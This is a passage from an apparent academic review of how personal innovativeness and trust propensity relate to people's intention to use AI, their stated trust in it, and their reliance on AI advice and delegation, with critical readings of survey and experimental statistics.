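The Ghanaian and Malaysian results are also consistent with each other, although only the Malaysian one is significant. Their coefficients, .066 and .137, differ by about one standard error of the difference, and two surveys of identical populations would often differ by that much. The effect sizes reported in the two papers imply that innovativeness adds very little to the explained variance in intention, about 0.1 percentage points in Ghana and 0.6 in Malaysia.

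Innovativeness is also hard to separate from everything else these surveys measure. The other predictors together explain about 72 per cent of the variation in innovativeness among the trainee teachers and 69 per cent among the account executives. Even after Naji and colleagues removed 69 respondents whose answers hardly varied, the estimated correlations between innovativeness and the other predictors, corrected for measurement error, ranged from .72 to .83. In Blut and colleagues' data, the strongest such correlation was .51.

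Personal innovativeness is supposed to exist before a person encounters any particular system, so it should not overlap so much with opinions about one. Perhaps respondents who are enthusiastic about AI agree with every favourable statement in the questionnaire, including those about themselves. Naji and colleagues also describe personal innovativeness as the capacity to persuade others to use a technology, which is closer to opinion leadership than to willingness to try something new. A low coefficient in such a survey is weak evidence about the trait that Agarwal and Prasad defined.

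The study of companion robots avoids part of this problem because it includes optimism about technology. Innovative older people found the robots more useful and easier to use than equally optimistic people who were less innovative. The *t* values in the table measure how certain these effects are. With 452 people, they correspond to partial correlations of roughly .2, so the effects are modest. People who found the robots more useful and easier to use also felt more positive emotions about them, and those who felt more positive were more willing to use them. The antecedent model predicts this chain. Liu and colleagues did not test a direct path from innovativeness to willingness, so their results can't show whether the chain accounts for the whole effect.

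They also found that the trait's effects did not differ significantly by gender, level of education, or age (under 70 versus 70 and over). But they recruited participants partly through social media groups and required them to have used companion robots or know something about them. Older people who avoid new technology altogether were therefore unlikely to take part, although their reactions to a robot would be the most informative about low innovativeness.

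### Asking people who already use AI about their intentions

All four surveys measured all their variables in one questionnaire, and two used student samples, which may overstate how much innovativeness matters for other people. Blut and colleagues found that innovativeness correlated with intention at .42 in student samples and .32 in others, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

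Stated intention is especially hard to interpret when a system is already popular. Lone and colleagues found a coefficient of .78 between intention and use of ChatGPT, and multiplied it by the .58 between innovativeness and intention to get an indirect effect of innovativeness on use of .45. They measured use with two questions in the same survey. A student who uses ChatGPT every evening will naturally say that she intends to use it, so her stated intention may mostly describe what she already does. In that case, use would be influencing stated intention, and the .45 would not show that innovativeness leads to use.

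The same may be true of clinical AI. In three samples with 478 people, Dingel and colleagues found a corrected correlation of .85 between intention and use, compared with .50 for technology in general. Clinicians often can't choose their own software, so it would be surprising if they acted on their intentions so much more reliably than other people.

The Malaysian survey accepted only people who knew about AI but had never used it at work. This is an advantage, though the paper gives it little attention. Respondents' answers can't simply describe existing habits at work, and the trait was designed for people who have not yet tried a technology. Innovativeness still predicted intention in this group, though only slightly once the other nine predictors were included. The survey had no second round a few months later to find out who had actually started using AI.

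A second survey round would also help establish the direction of the effect. A person who has enjoyed using a chatbot for a year may start to see herself as someone who likes experimenting with technology, which would raise her score on the innovativeness scale. Among the trainee teachers, innovativeness correlated at .64 with both use of generative AI and intention to use it. We can't tell from a single survey how much of this comes from innovative people taking up AI and how much from AI users coming to see themselves as innovative.

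### Moderation remains open for AI

None of the four surveys tested whether innovativeness changes the effect of another belief. Naji and colleagues deliberately left moderators out of their model. Liu and colleagues tested whether gender, age and education change the effect of innovativeness, but not whether innovativeness changes the effect of usefulness. The two meta-analyses can't answer this question either, because they pool correlations between pairs of variables, which don't show whether one variable changes the effect of another.

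Arthur and colleagues came closest to testing the interaction. In a second analysis, they used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of characteristics that go with a strong intention. Innovativeness played a part in some of the combinations they found, depending on how much support, enjoyment and habit the trainee teachers reported. This suggests that the trait may matter more in some circumstances than in others. But the method only identifies combinations that are sufficient for an outcome. It doesn't estimate how much an extra point of usefulness or support adds for an innovative person compared with a cautious one, so it can't replace a test of the interaction.

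Adding a product term to the analysis of surveys like these would not establish whether innovativeness moderates the effect of usefulness, because the two are too highly correlated (about .80 in the Malaysian data). If both are normally distributed, their product correlates at .88 with the square of usefulness, so researchers could easily mistake a curved effect of usefulness for moderation. Including the square in the equation would guard against this, but separating two such similar terms would require far more than 273 respondents.

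Blut and colleagues found a correlation of .33 between innovativeness and usefulness. At that level, the product of the two would correlate at only .44 with the square of either one. Researchers who want to test Agarwal and Prasad's hypothesis on AI therefore need, above all, a measure of innovativeness that doesn't depend on people's opinion of AI. They could ask about new technology in general, some weeks before mentioning any AI system. Better still, they could vary the system's usefulness, for instance by giving randomly chosen accountants a version that also fills in the invoices. Usefulness would then be unrelated to innovativeness by design.

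Until someone runs such a test, a company has no good reason to advertise an AI system's usefulness mainly to innovative employees on the theory that they will give usefulness more weight. The antecedent model, which has more support, is a reason to focus on cautious employees instead. Innovative employees probably think well of the system already, while their cautious colleagues have yet to see how it is useful.

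## Evidence on trust propensity and stated trust in AI

Personal innovativeness predicts very little once researchers control for people's opinions of the system. Trust propensity might predict more, since in the model by Mayer and colleagues it affects trust even after people have judged the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Research on trust between people at work suggests how much of the effect of propensity remains when those judgements are held constant.

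### Managers and colleagues as a baseline

Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, pooled studies of how much people trust their managers and colleagues. Ten samples, with 1,514 people in total, included measures of both propensity and trust. The correlation between the two was .20, or .27 after correction. At the corrected value, about 59 per cent of people with above-median propensity would also be above the median in trust. Trust correlated much more strongly with judgements of the particular manager or colleague, with corrected correlations of .67 for ability, .63 for benevolence and .62 for integrity.

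In an equation with all four predictors, ability had a coefficient of .39, benevolence .26, integrity .15 and propensity .12. Standardized coefficients have a convenient property here, because they split a correlation into two parts:

> correlation of propensity with trust (.27) = its own coefficient (.12) + what it shares with the three judgements (.15)

A little under half of the correlation therefore remains when people judge the other party to be equally able, kind and honest. This effect is small but fairly credible, because Colquitt and colleagues corrected for measurement error and excluded trust questionnaires that also asked about competence or honesty. Those questionnaires would have mixed trust with the judgements that are supposed to explain it.

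Participants in these studies generally knew the people they were rating. Colquitt and colleagues note that propensity should matter most with unfamiliar parties, so the correlation might be stronger for a new AI system than for a manager the participant has known for five years.

### What reviews of trust in AI found

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled data from 65 articles and sorted the possible influences on trust into characteristics of the user, the AI system and the situation. All three groups significantly predicted trust. But the user characteristics included abilities as well as traits, so the result for the whole group doesn't establish how much trust propensity contributes.

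Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, analysed trust propensity separately. Across 12 studies with 3,413 people, propensity had a corrected correlation of .25 with trust in AI, almost the same as with trust in managers and colleagues. Perceived ability was again a much better predictor, at .70.

The estimate of .25 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .09 to .41. Yu filled in an average value where studies had not reported the reliability of their questionnaires, and this made a substantial difference for only three variables, including propensity. The analysis also defines trust broadly, counting beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

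Results also varied widely between studies. The 80 per cent credibility interval runs from −.09 to .58, so propensity might be irrelevant in one setting and quite important in another. This may be partly because Yu defines propensity as a tendency to trust "others", which most people would take to mean other people.

The same analysis groups personal innovativeness with affinity for technology and attachment to it. This category had a corrected correlation of .65 with trust in AI, based on eight studies with 2,603 people. Perhaps enthusiasm for technology increases trust in AI more than a trusting nature does. But results varied so much across the studies that the upper end of the credibility interval is 1.11, which is impossible for a correlation, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact figure.

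### Two routes from propensity to intention

Suppose Ana has a higher trust propensity than Ben, and she also has a stronger intention to use the loan software. Her propensity could have led to this in two ways:

> through judgement: propensity → perceived trustworthiness → trust → intention to use
>
> beyond judgement: propensity → trust → intention to use

When propensity works through judgement, Ana sees the same error as Ben but considers it less serious. When it works beyond judgement, they agree about how good the software is, but Ana needs less evidence before she relies on it. Colquitt and colleagues quote the sociologists David Lewis and Andrew Weigert, who described trust as a "leap" beyond what reason and experience alone would justify. Propensity might determine how large a leap a person is willing to make.

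The difference matters to the bank, because accurate figures on the software's performance would win Ben over only if he underrates it.

Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025), in *Propensity Matters*, examined both routes in a survey about ChatGPT. Their 105 respondents, nearly all students at a Swiss university, rated three aspects of its trustworthiness: performance (how competent and reliable it is), process (how understandable and predictable it is) and purpose (whether its developers mean well). Trust here is the attitude that the system will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, gave the same questions to 97 employees of a large Swiss bank.

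| Path | Students | Bank employees |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity → performance | .55 | .56 |
| Propensity → process | .38 | .33 |
| Propensity → purpose | .25 | .35 |
| Performance → trust | .38 | .22 (not significant) |
| Process → trust | .13 (not significant) | .01 (not significant) |
| Purpose → trust | .21 | .30 |
| Propensity → trust | .26 | .34 |
| Trust → intention to use | .33 | .40 |

Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives its strength. Among the students, propensity reached trust through performance with a strength of .55 × .38, or .21. Process and purpose added .05 each, for a total of .31 through judgement. The path from propensity straight to trust was .26. The same calculation for the bank employees, with the figures for managers and colleagues alongside, gives this:

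| Link between propensity and trust | Managers and colleagues | ChatGPT, students | ChatGPT, bank employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through judgement | .15 | .31 | .23 |
| Beyond judgement | .12 | .26 | .34 |
| Total | .27 | .57 | .57 |

Both routes contribute in all three columns. The total for ChatGPT is twice the total for managers and colleagues, even though only the figure for managers and colleagues is corrected for measurement error. One likely reason is that the propensity questions in the ChatGPT surveys came from a questionnaire about automation, so they were about machines. The effect that carries through to intention is smaller, at .19 (.57 × .33) among the students and .23 among the bank employees.

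Only the path from performance to trust failed to replicate. Performance was the strongest predictor of trust among the students but was not significant among the bank employees (*p* = .083). Karg and colleagues suggest that the employees, whose bank does not use ChatGPT for work, had less opportunity to judge how well it performs and so relied more on their disposition. That is plausible, but the relationship may not differ between the groups, since the two coefficients are only about one standard error of the difference apart. Their weighted average of .33 is well above zero, so I would treat performance as a predictor of trust in both groups until a larger survey shows otherwise.

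The replication matters more for the three paths from propensity to the judgements. Karg and colleagues added these paths after the original model fitted the students' answers badly, and chose them partly because they would improve the fit. Paths chosen this way often disappear in new data, but all three were significant again among the bank employees.

Both surveys probably overestimate the direct path from propensity to trust. A few questions capture a person's opinion of ChatGPT only roughly (the scale for purpose had two). If someone thinks better of ChatGPT than their answers convey, the analysis may count the rest of that good opinion as an effect of propensity. Both surveys also measured everything at once, so people who had enjoyed using ChatGPT may have given more favourable answers about automated systems in general.

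The model did not fit the bank data well. It includes every possible link among propensity, the three judgements and trust, so the misfit must come from its only restriction, which is that only trust affects intention directly. Propensity, or one of the judgements, is therefore probably related to intention in a way that trust doesn't account for.

Cai, Jin and Chen (2022), in *Impacts of Personal Characteristics on User Trust in Conversational Recommender Systems*, found a direct path of this kind, from trust propensity to the intention to use a chatbot again. They had 148 people look for songs with a music chatbot and then rate it. More trusting people rated the conversation more highly, and those who did so found the chatbot more trustworthy. Propensity did not significantly predict the trustworthiness rating beyond this indirect effect. The rating came from a single statement, that the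 chatbot can be trusted, which is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to a willingness to be vulnerable. People may therefore have expressed some of their willingness to rely on the chatbot only when asked about using it again.

### Trusting people and trusting machines

The PTT-A study found that the propensity to trust machines predicted ratings of two robots better than the propensity to trust people did. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) compared the two propensities across a wider range of systems, in four online experiments with 902 Americans. Each participant answered questions about both propensities, then read a short description of an AI system that had behaved either well or badly and rated how much they trusted it.

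One description varied the performance of an AI assistant that had helped the reader choose a phone plan. In the bad version, the plan had poor reception and too little data, and the reader was stuck with it for six months. Other descriptions varied the assistant's integrity. In the bad version, the assistant had put sponsored plans at the top of the list without saying so.

The table gives the correlation of each propensity with trust. In the third and fourth experiments, some participants rated their trust on the usual 12 statements and others on a short version with three.

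| System, and what the description varied | Machines, AI behaved badly | Machines, AI behaved well | People, AI behaved badly | People, AI behaved well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, performance | .15 | .67 | .03 | .27 |
| Phone-plan assistant, performance | .13 | .41 | .04 | .21 |
| Medical app, performance | −.09 | .53 | .27 | .23 |
| Self-driving car, integrity | .14 | .59 | −.03 | −.02 |
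| Phone-plan assistant, integrity | .31 | .43 | .01 | .30 |
| Flight-booking app, integrity | .45 | .46 | .07 | .35 |
| Assistant, performance (12 statements) | .47 | .73 | .02 | .08 |
| Assistant, performance (3 statements) | .31 | .54 | .14 | .11 |
| Assistant, integrity (12 statements) | .19 | .63 | .18 | .22 |
| Assistant, integrity (3 statements) | .21 | .55 | .07 | .22 |
| Average | .23 | .55 | .08 | .20 |

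I think the propensity to trust people is weakly related to stated trust in AI, although McGrath and colleagues conclude that the two are mostly unrelated. Only two of the twenty correlations were significant, but each group had about 45 members, so only a correlation of about .3 or more could be significant. The average over all twenty groups, with some 900 people, is .14, which is clearly above zero but much smaller than the average of .39 for the propensity to trust machines. A researcher who wants to predict trust in an AI system should therefore ask about trust in machines.

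These experiments can't separate the two routes, because the trust scale mixes statements about trust with statements about reliability and integrity. They did, however, measure the intention to follow the system's advice. With the system's behaviour held constant, the propensity to trust machines significantly predicted this intention in eight of ten analyses, with coefficients of .23 to .36. When stated trust was added as a predictor, the coefficient for propensity was close to zero in all ten.

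This supports the idea that propensity affects intention only through trust, contrary to what the music chatbot data suggest. But stated trust and intention were very similar in these experiments. In every analysis, the predictors together explained at least 70 per cent of the variance in intention, and trust accounted for most of that. Someone who has just agreed that she can trust the assistant is unlikely to say she wouldn't follow its recommendation, so there was little variance left for propensity to explain.

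### Why more trusting countries can trust AI less

*On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* compared 38 countries, using answers about trust in people from the World Values Survey and answers about AI from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Countries with more trust between people tended to have less trust in AI, with a correlation of −.35. This is the opposite of what one might expect if people who trust others are slightly more inclined to trust AI.

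Both findings can be true at once. Here are invented scores for three people in each of two countries:

| | Trust in people | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, first person | 5 | 2 |
| Country A, second person | 6 | 3 |
| Country A, third person | 7 | 4 |
| Country B, first person | 2 | 4 |
| Country B, second person | 3 | 5 |
| Country B, third person | 4 | 6 |

Trust in people and trust in AI can be positively correlated within countries even when their national averages are negatively correlated. In a hypothetical example, a person who trusts others one point more than a compatriot does also trusts AI one point more, but country A averages 6 for trust in people and 3 for trust in AI, while country B averages 3 and 5. The correlation between national averages depends on whatever makes the countries differ. For example, people in richer countries might trust one another more and also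 worry more about what AI will do to their jobs. Wealth would then produce a negative correlation between countries, even though trusting others doesn't make a person warier of AI. People in countries where officials are distrusted might also see a machine as the fairer alternative.

The comparison can't show how the two measures are related within a country, because the two surveys questioned different people. With only 38 countries, the correlation is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −.60 to −.03. The comparison also concerns trust in people, which was only weakly linked to trust in AI among the Americans in the experiments, so even a modest difference between countries could outweigh that link. A company choosing where to launch an AI product might find the national figures useful, but they can't show which customers in a given country will trust the product.

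### Does propensity change how people respond to a system?

In the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, the propensity to trust machines was more closely related to trust when the AI had behaved well. The difference appeared in all ten comparisons, though it was negligible for the flight-booking app. The researchers did not test this interaction, but their published correlations allow a rough test. Across the ten comparisons, the average difference is almost six standard errors from zero, far more than chance would produce.

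Moderation, however, means that the slopes differ, and a correlation can also rise because people's answers scatter less. The paper gives the standard deviations needed to calculate slopes for the first two experiments. In five of the six comparisons, the slope was steeper when the AI had behaved well. The exception was the flight-booking app, where the slope was .35 when the AI had behaved well and .48 when it had not.

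The pattern is clearest for the self-driving car in the first experiment. Someone who scored 4 out of 7 on propensity to trust machines would trust the car that had performed well about 1.3 points more than the one that had performed badly. For someone who scored 6, the difference would be 2.3 points. Trusting people responded more strongly to good performance, which roughly matches Mayer and colleagues' claim that propensity enhances the effect of ability.

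This pattern makes sense if a failure is more informative than a success. After six months with a useless phone plan, almost anyone would distrust the assistant, whatever they think of machines. After one good recommendation, people still don't know whether the next will be good, so they have to rely on their general expectations. McGrath and colleagues instead propose that after a failure, trust depends less on propensity than on whether people had expected machines to be nearly perfect, but they did not measure that expectation.

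Cai and colleagues tested moderation directly, with systems that differed less drastically. One version of their music chatbot only responded to requests, while the other also made its own suggestions. Half of the participants had the simple task of finding five songs they liked. The others had to explore different genres, build a playlist of 20 songs and then pick the best five.

Trust propensity showed no interaction with the type of chatbot on any of the five outcomes, which included perceived trust and intention to use. This is weak evidence that no interaction exists, because the data for perceived trust are compatible with a slope of propensity from about .5 lower to .4 higher for the chatbot that made suggestions. A difference of either size would matter on a seven-point scale.

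Task difficulty interacted with trust propensity on two outcomes. On the complex task, more trusting people found the chatbot easier to use, and their propensity had a stronger effect on their intention to use it again. Cai and colleagues suggest that trusting people make better use of the chatbot's guidance when they get stuck. The interaction was not significant for perceived trust.

I doubt that these two results would replicate. Both were only just significant, and the analysis tested 70 interactions between personal characteristics and the type of chatbot or task. Eight were significant, when chance alone would produce three or four. Without the other predictors in the equation, propensity correlated with intention almost equally on the complex task (.32) and the simple one (.27). One of the two propensity statements was about trusting "the recommender", so the scale partly measured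 people's attitude to the kind of system they were about to use.

The evidence for moderation is therefore strongest where the systems differed most, when one AI had clearly served its user well and the other clearly had not. Neither research team varied whether people saw an explanation, so their results don't show whether the loan software's reasons would do more to win over Ana than Ben.

### Is it the same question twice?

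A sceptic could object that all these correlations are trivial because they show only that people answer similar questions consistently. For example, the propensity scale that McGrath and colleagues used includes the statement "My tendency to trust machines is high", and their trust scale includes "I can trust the system". Anyone who agrees with the first is likely to agree with the second.

The objection applies most strongly to the two ChatGPT surveys. Respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, and many already knew ChatGPT. Karg and colleagues also did no factor analysis, so they did not check whether the propensity and trust questions measured different things.

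This objection is weaker against the experiments. Participants answered the propensity questions before they knew which system they would read about, so their opinion of it could not have influenced those answers. Their trust was at least one and a half standard deviations higher when the AI had behaved well than when it had behaved badly. When it had behaved badly, propensity correlated with trust at only .23 on average. If the two scales measured the same thing, participants would have reported similar trust however the AI had behaved.

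The word "trust" appears in one of the short trust scale's three statements, but in only one of the full scale's 12. If the repeated word produced the correlation with trust propensity, the correlation should be stronger for the short scale. It was weaker in three of the four comparisons and almost equal in the fourth (.21 and .19).

Propensity and trust are different things, but the propensity scale may still measure little more than a liking for technology. Yu found a correlation of .65 between propensity scores and attitudes to technology, which makes this a serious possibility. Neither the ChatGPT surveys nor the four experiments measured such attitudes alongside propensity, so they can't rule it out.

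## Whether the traits predict following AI advice and accepting automated decisions

Behaviour is a harder test of trust propensity than stated trust, because following an AI system's advice against one's own judgement can have serious consequences and merely saying that one trusts it does not. If the trait includes a readiness to rely on machines, people who score high on it should follow AI advice more often than others do. The prediction for personal innovativeness is less clear, because someone eager to try a system will not necessarily do what it recommends.

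### How to measure following

In most experiments on AI advice, participants first decide alone, then see the advice and can change their answer. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. Researchers can then count how often the final decision agrees with the advice, or how often a person switches to the advised decision. They can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves as a share of the distance to the advice:

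> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ana and Ben rate an applicant's risk from 0 to 100, and the bank declines anyone above 55. The software rates the applicant at 60, so it advises declining. After seeing the software's rating, Ana moves from 40 to 50 and Ben moves from 58 to 60.

| Measure | Ana (40, then 50) | Ben (58, then 60) |
|---|---|---|
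| Final decision agrees with the advice | No | Yes |
| Switches to the advised decision | No | No |
| Weight of advice | 10 ÷ 20 = .5 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

Ana moved halfway to the software's rating, but a researcher who counted only decisions would conclude that the rating had no influence on her. Ben's weight of advice is twice hers, although he moved only two points and would have declined the applicant anyway. The weight becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If Ben had changed his estimate to 64, his weight would have been 3. Some researchers cap the weight at 1 to avoid such values.

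These measures don't show whether people should have followed the advice. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and two rates measure it. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that she corrects after seeing correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initially correct decisions that she keeps after seeing wrong advice. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. To score high on both, a person has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

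### Stated trust and behaviour

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how closely trust and following AI advice go together. They showed 208 participants eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, and participants could open two documents with the evidence. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the incorrect ones.

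People who trusted the system more also used its verdicts more often, with a correlation of .43. Trust accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance in how often people used the verdicts. Even this figure may be too high, because participants rated their trust after the task, when they already knew how often they had found the verdicts convincing.

The paper also reports a positive overall correlation between trust and following (.43) but negative correlations within each of the three groups that saw different explanations (−.35, −.17 and −.35). This could only happen if the groups differed greatly in both trust and following, and they did not. A reversed sign is the most likely explanation, but the .43 deserves some caution until someone resolves the discrepancy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) doesn't resolve it, because it reprints the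 same experiment as a thesis chapter.

People can also rely on a system they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about getting help with their studies. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it anyway, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers did not observe the students using AI.

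*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a larger experiment, found a similar split. Its 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. Experts recommended the budget, and a chatbot then argued against them. In every version of the experiment, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Those who trusted the chatbot more relied on it more. But people who rated their own AI literacy higher also relied on it more, even though they trusted its competence less.

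### How large an effect to expect

If trust propensity affects behaviour only through trust, its correlation with following AI advice should roughly equal its correlation with trust multiplied by the correlation between trust and following. In the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, the propensity to trust machines correlated with stated trust at .39 on average. Trust and following correlated at .43 in the fact-checking experiment, which gives an expected correlation of .17. They correlated at only .24 among the dermatologists described below, which gives .09.

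Correlations of this size are easy to miss. A study needs about 300 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .16, and nearly 1,000 for one of .09. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) concludes from two earlier studies of AI assistance that propensity to trust does not predict reliance. Unless those studies were large, they would probably have missed an effect of this size.

### Dermatologists and a fallible AI

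In *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, Küper and Krämer (2024) had 250 people assign pictures to periods of art with help from an AI system. Propensity to trust predicted trust in the system, and that trust affected their reliance on it. Most participants probably knew little about art history and had nothing at stake, so it is unclear whether the same would hold for experts making serious decisions.

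Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) addressed this in a later experiment, reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, and had it give wrong ratings for 5 of the 24 pictures.

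The dermatologists barely changed their ratings after seeing the AI's. Their average weight of advice was about .1, so a doctor who started at 40 and saw an AI rating of 80 would typically end up at 44. The following table covers the cases in which only the doctor or only the AI was right at first.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Doctor's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
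| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

Relative AI reliance was 139 out of 1,384, or 10 per cent, and relative self-reliance was 487 out of 569, or 86 per cent. Accuracy rose from 64 to 65 per cent. The doctors would have been right 79 per cent of the time if they had adopted every rating.

Trust propensity had a small effect. Doctors who scored one point higher on the five-point propensity scale trusted the AI about half a point more, and through this trust their weight of advice was .024 higher. In the loan example, if Ben gave the software a weight of .1, he would move from 40 to 42. Ana, whose propensity is one point higher, would move to about 42.5.

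This estimate covers only the effect that runs through trust. It excludes any separate effect, such as more trusting doctors checking the pictures more or less carefully. Küper and colleagues describe the mediation as complete, but the order of the measurements makes this hard to establish. The doctors completed the trust questionnaire, and apparently the propensity questionnaire too, after they had done the task and seen a summary of which ratings were correct. A doctor who had done well with the AI may therefore have described technology in general as more reliable.

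The researchers planned to test all the traits in one model, but dropped it because it fitted the data badly. They then analysed each trait separately, so the result for trust propensity doesn't control for the other traits. The paper also overstates how much of the variance in relative AI reliance trust explained. It reports 24 per cent, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 6 per cent. The paper appears to have reported the correlation, .24, as a percentage without squaring it.

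### More advice of every kind

A trusting person might follow more advice of every kind, or might follow more good advice but not more bad advice. Küper and colleagues cite Lee and See's suggestion that people with a high propensity to trust are better at recognizing when automation is trustworthy. If so, the trait should raise both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

Through trust in the AI, each additional point of trust propensity was associated with doctors correcting 2.5 percentage points more of their own errors after good advice, and abandoning 3 points more of their own correct answers after bad advice. The two figures are too close, given their margins of error, to say which effect is larger. Higher propensity thus made doctors somewhat more willing to follow the AI, but there was no sign that it made them better at telling when to do so.

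This is compatible with the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, in which good performance raised the trust of trusting people more than that of others. Those participants had read how well the system had performed. The dermatologists saw a rating for a particular lesion and could recognize one of the five errors only by reading the picture themselves, which a disposition to trust machines doesn't help with.

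Doctors who follow more AI advice, both correct and incorrect, can still become more accurate if the AI is right often enough when they disagree with it. In the table above, the AI was right in 71 per cent of the cases. If the estimates reflect a causal effect and every doctor had been one point more trusting, about 35 more errors would have been corrected and about 17 more correct answers lost, raising accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. With these estimates, being more trusting improves accuracy as long as the AI is right in at least 55 per cent of disagreements.

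The same trait could do harm where people already follow AI advice too much. In the experiment in *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024), people followed AI advice even when it contradicted their own assessment and other information they had, often with worse results for themselves and third parties. To judge whether trusting staff are a risk, a hospital would therefore need to know how accurate its system is and how much the staff follow it now.

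The rates depend on where researchers draw the line between right and wrong answers. In the dermatology study, any answer from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A doctor who changed her rating of a harmless lesion from 35 to 44 after the AI rated it 80 still leaned towards benign, but she counted as misled. In some of the 82 cases where doctors gave up a correct answer after bad advice, the AI may only have made them less sure.

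### Innovativeness and advice

None of these experiments measured personal innovativeness. Küper and colleagues listed innovativeness with IT among the ways earlier researchers had measured expertise with technology, but measured affinity for technology instead. Affinity had no significant effect on how much weight the dermatologists gave to the advice (−.013 per point, *p* = .37) or on their trust in the AI. In the art experiment, however, Küper and Krämer found that affinity predicted trust.

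Affinity may matter only for people who have little else to judge the system by. An art novice who enjoys technology may trust the system by default, while a dermatologist can compare its rating with what she sees. The two samples differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

These results are weak evidence about personal innovativeness, because affinity for technology isn't specific to new technology. There is also no strong reason to expect innovativeness to affect advice-taking. Someone who installs new loan software on the first day may still recalculate every score by hand and give the software's scores almost no weight. Innovativeness may instead affect who uses a system at all, and experiments that give every participant the same AI would not detect that effect.

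### Handing over the decision

People who get advice from an AI system see its answer before they decide, whereas people who delegate a decision to it commit to its answer before seeing it, which requires more trust. Examples of delegation include a loan officer letting software decide small loan applications by itself and a driver switching on automated steering.

Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, gave 244 students 100 pictures of skin and asked whether each showed cancer. For each picture, students chose whether to judge it themselves or let an automated system do it, and then saw the correct answer. Hass set the system to be right 60 per cent of the time, about as often as students in an earlier test. The students delegated a little over a third of the pictures.

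| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with the share of pictures delegated |
|---|---|
| Trust in automation, in described situations | .16 |
| Trust in this system, after five practice pictures | .14 |
| Trust in automation, on a reworded trust scale | .06 (not significant) |
| Trust in people | .09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to take risks | .05 (not significant) |
| Openness to experience | .02 (not significant) |
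| Trust in this system, after the task | .62 |

The first row is the best estimate of the trait's effect, and it is close to the .17 expected if propensity works through trust. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the trait delegated about five more pictures out of 100. The difference between .16 for trust in automation and .09 for trust in people is well within the margin of error for a sample of 244, so it doesn't show that trust in automation predicts delegation better. In the PTT-A study's imagined trust game, the scale for trust in machines was also no better than the scale for trust in people at predicting how much people sent to a robot.

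The null result in the third row is probably uninformative. In Hass's first study, with 349 students, that scale correlated at .42 with the questionnaire in the first row, but in the second study the correlation was .00. Two measures of the same attitude shouldn't become unrelated from one sample of students to the next, so something may have gone wrong with the questionnaire or its scoring.

Measuring trust afterwards can be misleading, as with the correlation of .62 in the last row. By then the students had received feedback on 100 pictures. Those who had seen the system do well had reason both to delegate more and to trust it more, whatever their initial disposition.

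It is unclear whether the trusting students gained from delegating. Students were right 67 per cent of the time on the pictures they kept, compared with 60 per cent for the system. They may have kept the easier pictures, so the difference is not necessarily a reason to delegate less.

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment that could show more precisely how trust propensity affects delegation. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot, which sorts 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time, depending on the round. If trusting players hand over more work in every round, propensity raises delegation. If they also respond more strongly to the robot's ability, propensity moderates the effect of ability on delegation. However, with about 100 participants, the experiment would have only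 about a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of .16 in any one round.

Research on automated driving measures delegation more realistically. Goroza and colleagues mention studies of partially automated cars in which drivers had to leave the car in control or take over when necessary. The experiments by McGrath and colleagues only described self-driving cars, so they do not show whether trusting people would take their hands off the wheel.

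### What high stakes do to a favourable attitude

The dermatologists had nothing material to lose by being wrong, and the students had at most an $8 gift card, whose value they believed depended on their performance. Chua, Pal and Banerjee (2023), in *AI-enabled investment advice*, examined a decision with higher stakes, though the investment was imaginary. They showed 368 people with stock market experience a fictional AI system's recommendation to buy a share. One group saw a blue-chip share, from a large and stable company, and the other saw a penny stock, whose price can swing sharply. Participants then rated their willingness to follow the recommendation from 1 to 7.

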